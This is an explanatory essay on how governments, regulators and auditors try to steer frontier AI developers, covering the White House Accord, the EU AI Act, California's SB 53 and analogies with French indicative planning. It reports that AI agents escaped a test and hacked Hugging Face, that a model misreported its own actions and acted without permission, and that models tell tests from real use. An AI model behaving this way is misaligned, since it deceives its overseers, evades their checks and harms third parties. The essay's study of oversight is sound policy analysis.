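# Steering AI developers from outside, and the reliability of their own safety commitments

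## What can an outside body see and change inside an AI developer?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, train the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which can do tasks as different as writing software and answering questions about chemistry. These developers decide which models to train, how thoroughly to test them and when to release them. Outside bodies such as governments, regulators, specialist model evaluators, investors and campaign groups want to influence those decisions. They don't make the decisions themselves, and most of what they know about them comes from the developers.

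In the economics of policy, an objective, or target, is an outcome the outside body wants, such as fewer serious incidents or continued innovation. A lever, or instrument, is something it sets itself, such as the size of a fine, a duty to publish test results, or a condition in a purchasing contract. A regulator can raise a fine as far as the law allows, but it cannot directly set the number of incidents. A higher fine reduces incidents only if it changes what people inside the companies do.

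### A release decision, stage by stage

In late September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to launch a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October when its own researchers raised concerns. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. However, it was better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's bar for safety, and OpenAI called off the public launch.

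The outside body's part in a decision like this comes at the start, when it sets a lever. Several levers applied to OpenAI that month. The US government had an arrangement for reviewing models before release. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The investigation concerned a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

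A lever works, if at all, by changing what the developer stands to gain or lose from each option. Other incentives work against it. OpenAI's annual developer conference was a day away, and the company had used earlier ones to launch products for software developers, whom Anthropic also wants as customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes a general pattern in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, while many of the harms from a bad release fall on third parties.

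Some invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Suppose a regulator sets a fine of $200 million for launching a model that has failed a safety test, and suppose a delay would cost the developer $50 million in lost business. The fine looks more than sufficient. But the developer will discount it by the chance that anybody outside ever learns of the failed test. If it puts that chance at one in five, the expected fine is $40 million and launching is the cheaper course. The fine deters only when the chance of discovery times the fine exceeds the cost of delay, which here means a chance above one in four. The regulator sets the fine. How likely discovery is depends heavily on the developer. (Real companies also care about their reputation, their staff and their own customers, so this is a crude model, but the discount applies to any penalty that depends on somebody finding out.)

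OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, set the bar and judged that the model fell short of it, and nobody outside had to agree. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so outsiders would also have had no standard procedure for checking the decision if OpenAI had judged the model just good enough. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" also leaves out details an outsider would want, such as how near the result came and whether the predecessor had faced the same bar.

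The developer then has to act on its decision, and an outsider can easily confuse the decision with the action. OpenAI decided not to launch the model publicly, but customers cannot observe whether its own staff keep using a shelved model, or with what restrictions. This matters because many of the publicly known incidents of 2026 came from internal models that OpenAI never meant to release.

The developer reports its conduct after the fact, in this case through a newspaper interview. The outside body then has to interpret the report, and people interpret the same event very differently. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta called it the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

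It is unclear whether outside pressure affected the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain gave the company's own standard as the reason. The California investigation may have strengthened that standard, made it easier for a worried researcher to win an argument, or had no effect. This uncertainty is a problem for a regulator, who needs to know whether the pressure worked before deciding whether to increase it.

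### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the general difficulty a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) to do something, but the agent has its own interests and the principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows. For example, a car owner wants a sound car at a low price, but the mechanic decides which parts to replace and the owner mostly sees the bill. The owner can pay for results, watch the work or get a second opinion, but each of these takes time or money.

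AI developers fit the principal-agent description only loosely. A company's owners choose its directors, who can dismiss its managers, but the Attorney General of California has no such power over OpenAI. The developer also answers to investors and customers, some of whom would like the next model sooner. So an outside body faces a principal's problems but has few of the powers. It loses influence because someone else makes the internal decisions, and loses more because the developer doesn't report everything it knows.

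Bengio and colleagues list what developers know and outsiders often do not: the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the model's results on internal tests. Companies have some good reasons for withholding this information, including trade secrets and security. Outsiders cannot rebuild a leading model to find out, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also have in-house systems that are more capable than any they sell.

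In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI. They predicted that without public investment in measurement the gap would widen, and that unwelcome surprises would then push legislators into hurried and badly informed laws. Clark worked at Anthropic. They made the modest proposal that governments test systems any ordinary customer could buy, and said explicitly that they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal property. That was a reasonable place to start in 2021, but it would have missed much of the trouble of 2026, because a government that tests products on the market learns nothing about a model used only by the developer's employees and test rigs.

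In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offered them, depending on what each assessment requires, saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the engineers who did the work. Legislators and members of the public ordinarily have access to none of these.

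The developer's advantage over outsiders has limits. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which means testers can miss a dangerous ability. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI missed them, even an outsider with access to all its files might have learned of the escape late. Better access helps outsiders learn what the developer knows, but it doesn't improve the developer's understanding of its own models.

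### Orders, incentives and requests

An outside body can influence an AI developer's decisions in three ways. An order legally requires the developer to do something. An incentive leaves the choice to the developer but changes the benefits or drawbacks of its options. A request also leaves the choice to the developer, and carries no formal penalty for refusing.

In the lawsuit Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, California wants a court to order the company to stop breaking the law and to develop and test its models safely, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state also wants OpenAI to pay for its violations. A payment cannot undo the attack on Hugging Face, but it would change the financial incentives for OpenAI and for other developers watching the case.

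A legal order has more force than a request, but it may still not get an outside body the information it needs. In the complaint, which The Vanguard USA quotes, the state's lawyers say that OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoena with a little material that was already public, some "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. His office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson pointed to a detailed technical report, an independent report that the company commissioned, and its notices to the organisations affected. No court has yet tested the allegations. If the state's account is right, even the officials with the strongest legal powers in this case were relying largely on what OpenAI had chosen to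 publish.

Requests have been the more common tool. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US Commerce Department early versions of their models for assessment before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A broader framework followed in August. Under it, developers may voluntarily hand certain models to the government for up to 30 days before launch, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, which also reported that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. The government therefore gets a realistic view of the product, but only after the developer has made nearly all the choices that shaped it.

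Requests are hard to distinguish from incentives. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human-rights groups and others, points out in *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* that governments can "jawbone" companies, or pressure them informally by threatening regulation or withholding benefits. Critics see something similar in the August arrangement. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, called it a de facto licensing regime, and some people in the industry fear that customers will move towards models that look "government-approved". A fair test is whether a company loses sales or a contract by saying no. If it does, it was facing an incentive, however the invitation was worded.

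### The four documents in which developers describe themselves

Outsiders see so little directly that they rely on self-reports, which are statements a developer makes about its own conduct or models without anyone outside having checked them. Four kinds of document matter most.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires. Companies usually make it jointly at a government's invitation, and its main readers are that government and the press. It tends to be short and general. A safety framework is longer and is meant to last. The developer uses it to describe which model capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them, such as restricting access to the model. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and found that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, where they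 set thresholds, and what crossing a threshold triggers. Regulators and outside researchers read these frameworks to learn in advance what a company has committed to do.

A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Researchers, journalists and business customers read it, often on launch day. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, and its readers include the victims, security engineers who want to fix the same vulnerability elsewhere, and now state prosecutors. Hindustan Times reported that developers disclosed several of the breakouts of 2026 weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and committed to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain".

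The documents are more useful when read together. A company may promise a government that it will have a safety framework. The framework sets a threshold, the system card gives a test result to compare with that threshold, and a later incident report may show that the test missed something. A patient reader can check the documents for contradictions, but the same company wrote all of them, and some may be missing. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that they shelve or keep in house may never get one.

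### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 Accord

Promises came first and legal duties followed in Europe and California. The US federal government then went back to a promise.

- **July 2023:** Seven American companies gave the Biden administration voluntary commitments on safety testing, security and public trust.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies from several countries promised, at the AI summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks.
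- **August 2025:** The European Union's first legal duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply under its AI Act.
- **January 2026:** California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect and made safety frameworks and incident reports a legal duty for large developers.
- **September 2026:** Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

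## How does planning without commands work, and what has it achieved?

Governments steered whole industries by voluntary means long before the White House Accord. Economists call this indicative planning. A government publishes targets and shared forecasts, usually adds some subsidies or cheap credit, and leaves each firm free to do something else. Under directive planning, as in the Soviet Union, the state sets quotas that managers must meet.

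France and Japan used indicative planning most consistently. The French case is more useful here because economists tried to measure what planning achieved there, then disagreed about whether it could be measured.

### The French Plan

In January 1946 Charles de Gaulle, who led France's provisional government, created a General Planning Commission and put Jean Monnet in charge. France's national income in 1945 had been little more than half its 1929 level. The country had one tractor for every 200 people working the land, compared with one for every 43 in the United States.

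Monnet never had more than 35 senior officials, far too few to know what every coal mine and cement works could do, so he brought together people who did know. In the first year, more than a thousand of them sat on eighteen "modernisation commissions". The one for electricity had 22 members, including six heads of firms, three trade unionists, five experts and four civil servants. Members described what their industry could produce and would need, and the planners compared the answers. If the power stations expected to burn more coal than the mines expected to dig, somebody had to revise a plan. By the late 1950s the planners did this more formally, using national accounts to set a growth target for the whole economy and to check whether the separate figures were consistent with it.

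The first Plan set 1950 production targets for coal, steel, electricity, rail transport, cement and farm machinery. The planners also wanted total output to regain its 1938 level by 1948, reach the higher 1929 level by 1949, and exceed that by a quarter in 1950. France missed some of these goals, and no firm faced a penalty for missing its own.

Firms could legally ignore the Plan, but the government had other ways to influence them. It owned the coal, electricity and rail industries. A fairly small number of firms controlled steel, cement and farm machinery, and their owners had reason to fear that the state would nationalise them next. When steelmakers wanted public capital to expand, the government made mergers and restructuring a condition. French governments were also relaxed about competition law and offered tax breaks, export subsidies, research money and cheap loans from state banks.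 A firm could lose its loan if it ignored the Plan.

### Was it the information or the money?

The early targets came with a great deal of money. In 1949 and 1950, American aid under the Marshall Plan provided between half and nine-tenths of the French Plan's resources. The French government sold imports that the aid had paid for and put the proceeds into its Plan. The aid made up about a fifth of all French investment from 1948 to 1952. Without it, some projects, such as large steel rolling mills, would probably not have gone ahead, even with good forecasts of steel demand.

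Oil, pharmaceuticals and cars also grew quickly, although they lay outside the six favoured sectors and found their own customers and capital. Perhaps their managers invested more boldly because they had seen the planners' figures for steel and power, or they may have made the same investments anyway. Comparing them with the favoured industries can't show which explanation is right, because those industries got targets and money together. To isolate the effect of information, one would need to compare industries that had published targets but no favours with similar industries that had neither.

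At least one early success came from bargaining in the commissions and owed little to forecasts or money. The Manpower Commission proposed lengthening the working week to 48 hours, which eventually became normal. The Communist and Christian trade unions had approved the Plan, and the government could hardly have imposed longer hours on workers who rejected them.

### Meade's case for sharing forecasts

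James Meade, a British economist, gave the theoretical argument in *The Theory of Indicative Planning* (1970). He started from an imaginary economy in which people can buy and sell every good for delivery at any future date. A carmaker in that economy could order its 1975 steel in 1970, and the steelmaker would see the order and build the furnace. Real economies have forward markets for some commodities and little else, so firms have to guess what others will do.

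A bad guess can be self-fulfilling. Suppose carmakers would like 1.5 million tonnes of steel in five years, but plan for 1 million because they doubt that the mills will have more. The mills see those plans and build only enough capacity for 1 million. Both industries predicted correctly, but they are worse off than if they had planned for 1.5 million.

Meade proposed that the government simulate the missing markets. It gathers buyers and sellers, proposes a set of future prices, and asks how much each would buy or sell at those prices. Where planned purchases exceed planned sales, it raises the price and asks again. Once the plans match, it publishes them. It doesn't need to give orders, because every firm has already said it would choose to buy or sell those amounts at those prices.

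Planning without commands works only if the firms are uncertain mainly about each other. Meade separated uncertainty about what other people in the market will do from uncertainty about the world, such as the weather or new inventions. Firms can remove the first kind by talking to each other. Planners could deal with the second kind only by preparing a separate forecast for each way events might turn out, and just ten yes-or-no events would require 1,024 forecasts.

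Planning without commands also depends on firms answering honestly. A small firm gains little by lying, since its answer barely changes the total, but a large one might exaggerate its expansion plans to deter a rival from building.

AI development fits these conditions rather poorly. It has few leading developers, and each is large enough to gain from misleading the others. Much of the uncertainty is also technical, since developers often do not know what their next models will be able to do.

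### Evaluations of the French Plan

Estrin and Holmes (1983), in *French planning and industrial policy*, concluded that planning contributed a great deal to French industrial policy and performance until the mid-1960s, and less after that. They gave both economic and political reasons for the decline. Regulating every industry at once is inherently difficult in a complex economy, and this difficulty helped push the planners out of their traditional place in the French elite. In the late 1970s the planners took on the more modest job of supplying information to officials who were restructuring industries exposed to world competition.

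The forecasts became less accurate over time. The Fourth Plan (1962–1965) came closest to its goals. During the Fifth, the strikes and protests of May 1968 pushed prices up sharply, although growth held. The 1973 oil crisis halved growth across the rich countries and wrecked the Sixth. While preparing the Seventh, the French found the first international scenarios too gloomy and chose more ambitious targets for growth and jobs, but a second oil crisis followed in 1979. Most of this was Meade's other kind of uncertainty, which French firms could not have removed by discussing their plans in the commissions. France had also joined the European common market in 1957, so its firms increasingly depended on foreign customers and competitors who were not on the commissions.

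Murrell (1990), in *Result-Oriented and Process-Oriented Evaluations of Indicative Planning*, objected to judging planning by its results alone, for example by reading this record as success until about 1965 and then failure. He was replying to a later and wider study, Estrin and Holmes (1990), *Indicative planning in developed economies*. He argued that information about results unavoidably has gaps, so evaluators must also examine the process.

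He might be right, because nobody can observe the France of 1946 to 1965 without a Plan. West Germany had no such plan in the 1950s and grew faster, but it differed from France in many other ways. The accuracy of a plan's forecasts is also a poor guide to its effect. An electricity target might be met because the planners understood the industry or because the state paid for the power stations. A forecast can also fail because it was useful. If planners warn of a cement shortage, firms may build more kilns and prevent it.

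An evaluator following Murrell would ask whether commission members learned anything new, and whether anyone changed an investment because of it. Learning alone would not be enough, since a commission could hold frank and well-informed meetings for years without affecting any factory. The most convincing evidence would be a specific decision that a firm changed after an exchange.

*How economics frames political debates* (Angeletti, 2021) uses archives and forty interviews to study the process behind the Sixth Plan. In 1966 economists in the French administration began work on FIFI, a computer model of the economy with about 1,600 equations. They used it to simulate France in 1975 so that officials, employers and trade unionists on the commissions could compare policies.

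Angeletti argues that the modellers shaped the debate before it began by choosing which parts of economic life would appear in the model and what role each would play. For example, wages were much easier to argue about if the model treated them as something the government could use to steer the economy, rather than as an outcome of its other policies. These choices brought some political options into public debate and kept others out. Angeletti did not try to measure whether the Plan raised output, but his study gives good reason to doubt that a shared forecast is ever neutral. The French state had a near-monopoly on forecasting in the 1960s, whereas in AI the developers hold most of the relevant information, so they can decide what a shared forecast includes.

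### Two developers decide whether to wait

An example with invented numbers shows when an announcement can and can't change what companies do. Two developers each have a new model and must either wait for more safety tests or release it now. The table gives the benefit to one developer, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 4 | 0 |
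| **Developer releases** | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do better if they both wait (4 each) than if they both release (2 each). But waiting is risky, because a developer that waits while its rival releases gets nothing.

Let *p* be a developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will wait. Waiting is then worth 4*p* on average, and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Waiting is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which is when *p* is above 2/3. So two developers who each put *p* at 1/2 will both release, although each would prefer that both wait. Now suppose a government announces that both companies intend to wait, and each company's estimate rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Both then wait without any fine or subsidy, which is the effect Meade hoped for.

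The announcement works only if the rival believes it. A developer that secretly plans to release gets 3 if its rival waits and only 2 if its rival releases, so it wants the rival to wait and would make the same promise as an honest developer. A careful rival therefore learns nothing from the promise alone. Robert Aumann, a game theorist, raised this problem in 1990 about a game with the same structure. To change the rival's estimate of whether the developer will wait, the promise needs to come with something that would put a dishonest developer at a disadvantage, or with someone who can check that the developer is waiting.

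Suppose the benefit of releasing alone is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to launch would win most of the customers. Releasing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. For every possible value of *p*, this is more than 4*p*, the value of waiting, so a developer does better by releasing even if it is certain its rival will wait. Even honest announcements have no effect here, and both companies end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

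With a penalty *f* for any release, waiting becomes better when *p* is above 2 − *f*. A penalty just over 1 makes waiting the best reply to a rival that will certainly wait. A penalty over 2 makes waiting best whatever the rival does, so nobody needs to announce anything. Between those levels, penalties and announcements work together. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a developer waits if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait. A reward for waiting works just as well as a penalty for releasing, which is one way to understand the cheap loans in France.

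It would help a government to know which of these situations the real companies are in, but executives' public statements are not much of a guide. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spent September 2026 calling for the industry to slow down. An executive could sincerely want that in either situation, because in both, the companies do better if they both wait than if they both release. The situations differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped.

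### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 fits on a single page. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out, they agreed to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that prevent models from hacking or getting into systems they should not
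- an internal team to make sure that these controls work
- an independent external auditor to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The Accord's text does leave open turning the four steps into law "over time". In France the unspoken threat of nationalisation gave owners a reason to cooperate, and a threat of legislation could do the same here. But Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation, so the companies had little reason to fear it from him, although state laws are a separate source of pressure.

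The Accord leaves the companies a lot of freedom over the audits. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. Until they do, six auditors could each measure something different and all report success. Monnet's planners could at least compare the coal figures with the electricity figures, and trade unionists, outside experts and civil servants sat at the same table.

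The meetings also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warned that setting standards jointly may raise antitrust concerns, and noted that plaintiffs had already sued over an alleged agreement among developers to "pace" their work. A conversation that would let rivals trust one another to wait for safety tests is very similar to one in which they would agree to keep products off the market. France relaxed its competition law, and its planners could hold such conversations openly.

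Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Every additional rival makes the waiting game harder, and each signatory already has five rivals among the other signatories. If it thinks each of them is 90% likely to wait, independently of the others, the chance that all five wait is only 59%. If a single early release is enough to spoil the benefit of waiting, that is below the two-thirds needed in the first version of the example, and the developer would need to be about 92% sure of each rival.

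None of the four commitments is a promise to wait. The Accord might make a company more confident that its rivals are also paying for monitoring and audits, and that could be enough if these take little money and time. But if a thorough audit would delay a launch by months, the companies' situation is closer to the version of the example in which announcements fail.

The Accord had no deadlines for its first two months. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House was less firm about the board committees, saying the companies "will aim" to convene them by 31 January to review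 compliance.

Deadlines make it easier to see who has failed to act. But they mostly test whether companies act, and a company can hire an auditor without giving that auditor much to look at. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, noted that there is no deadline for completing an audit and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover. Faisal also reported that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That may save time, but if the group merges six answers into one, officials will find it harder to notice differences between the companies' accounts.

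Murrell's objection also applies to these milestones. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November, before the task force had set any deadline, so if it has an auditor in place on 31 December, that will be weak evidence that the Accord had an effect. Better evidence would be a company accepting outside checks only after the meeting, having refused them before, or a board committee delaying a release after receiving an auditor's report.

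### Chinese targets and Japanese guidance

China's government has published targets much closer in form to Monnet's. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative. The initiative's targets are for AI agents and a new generation of intelligent devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The opinions also call for more financial support, and Monnet's targets were also backed by money. China has binding rules on AI too, but these targets are about how widely people and firms use the technology. They could make developers less cautious, since a developer that expects a rush of subsidised customers has more to gain by launching first. If China passes 70% in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the target contributed, because use of AI was rising quickly without it.

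Japan passed a law in May 2025 to promote the development and use of AI. People often call it non-binding, which is roughly right for companies, since they have a duty to cooperate with government policy on AI but face no fines if they don't. It does bind the government, which must draw up a national plan through a headquarters led by the prime minister. Officials can also investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give the companies guidance or advice. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, the companies hire the people who examine them. Japanese firms have long followed informal guidance from ministries, partly because they expect to need the same ministry's goodwill later. A foreign developer that needs little from a Japanese ministry has less reason to follow it.

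## Which legal and commercial levers reach an AI developer, and what do they change?

Most levers on AI developers don't depend on goodwill, unlike Japanese guidance. An outside body may be able to make a developer publish something, shut it out of a market, raise its costs, sue it, or cut off its funding or chips. But people inside the company still decide how to respond, and they can often meet the formal requirements while training and testing models much as before.

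### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", by default those whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

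The Act is general, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice with more detailed procedures. The Commission published the Code in July 2025. A developer that signs its safety chapter promises to maintain a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each covered model. In return, the developer gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused in July 2025, so it had the same legal duties but had to find its own way to show compliance.

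The Commission could not penalise anyone under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that it can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

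The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Each request must include a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

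Requests like these give compliance staff a reason to ask awkward questions inside the company. If the AI Office asks who outside the company tested a model, and nobody did, the company must arrange a test or risk admitting a breach. But it could pay an outside firm to run a brief test on a narrow question, then truthfully name that firm in its answer.

By October the Commission had turned to the summer's hacking incidents. The AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires,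 but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Reporting duties can't bring such incidents to light if the developer hasn't noticed them.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers models still in testing (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Some lawyers say it covers only models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts accept this, developers will have a strong financial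 reason to contain their test models. If they don't, a developer could avoid these duties by keeping its riskiest models in-house.

These enforcement powers are too new to judge. Virkkunen said in November that the first step is always to request information, and that formal investigations could follow.

### California's SB 53

The main duties in SB 53 apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must:

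- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and says how far outside evaluators were involved
- report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

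Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) records a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which a company can incur by breaking its own framework. If a manager wants to skip a test described in the framework, a cautious employee can now argue that doing so might break the law, whereas before 2026 it would have broken only a company promise.

However, the developer writes the framework. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the company sets danger thresholds and uses outside assessors, but does not say where to set a threshold or how thorough a test must be. A developer can therefore describe an undemanding approach and follow it. The penalty may encourage this, because it is easier to prove that a company failed to run a specific test by a promised date than that it failed to carry out "appropriate evaluation".

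*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the general design. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The law's main purpose, on this view, is to produce evidence for better laws later. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, expected the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

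The law's first big test exposed another problem. The attack on Hugging Face fell outside it, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or injury
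- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

About 700 agents spent two and a half days attacking another company, but nobody died or was injured. The deception category doesn't require injury, but the developer has to decide whether the behaviour showed a large enough increase in risk, and the developer can easily decide that it didn't.

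According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm before passing the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of internal models from the material that companies must publish. Companies now send confidential summaries of those assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

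The public can't request the incident reports either, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even the legislators who receive them may see redacted versions. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, which won't show which developer had which incidents. Until then, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the reporting duty is working.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have been trying to improve its reputation. It may also have had a commercial reason, since a law that makes rivals spend more on safety helps a company that plans to do so itself. In November, California published recommendations for further legislation that would add safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers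 (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### New York, Illinois and the Federal Trade Commission

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A shorter deadline gives a company less time to prepare its account, but reporting still depends on someone in the company recognising the incident.

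Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which might provide the checking that SB 53 lacks, depending on what the auditors can see. It's too early to judge either law.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed other ways to have outsiders check AI developers. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers, which would give those developers some protection from injury lawsuits. This would reward developers for accepting scrutiny, but they could choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. It would have affected developers only if they had some reason to hire an auditor.

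The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under a law that long predates the AI industry. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation can force a company to assemble records and explain gaps between its claims and its conduct. The company can close such a gap by improving its conduct or by claiming less.

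### Lawsuits under older laws

California sued OpenAI in November under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It did not base the suit on SB 53, and neither of the laws it used requires the state to show that 50 people died.

The standard penalty is small, though. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, but it might count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the state's demands for court orders to change its practices and for the surrender of any profits from the alleged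 violations.

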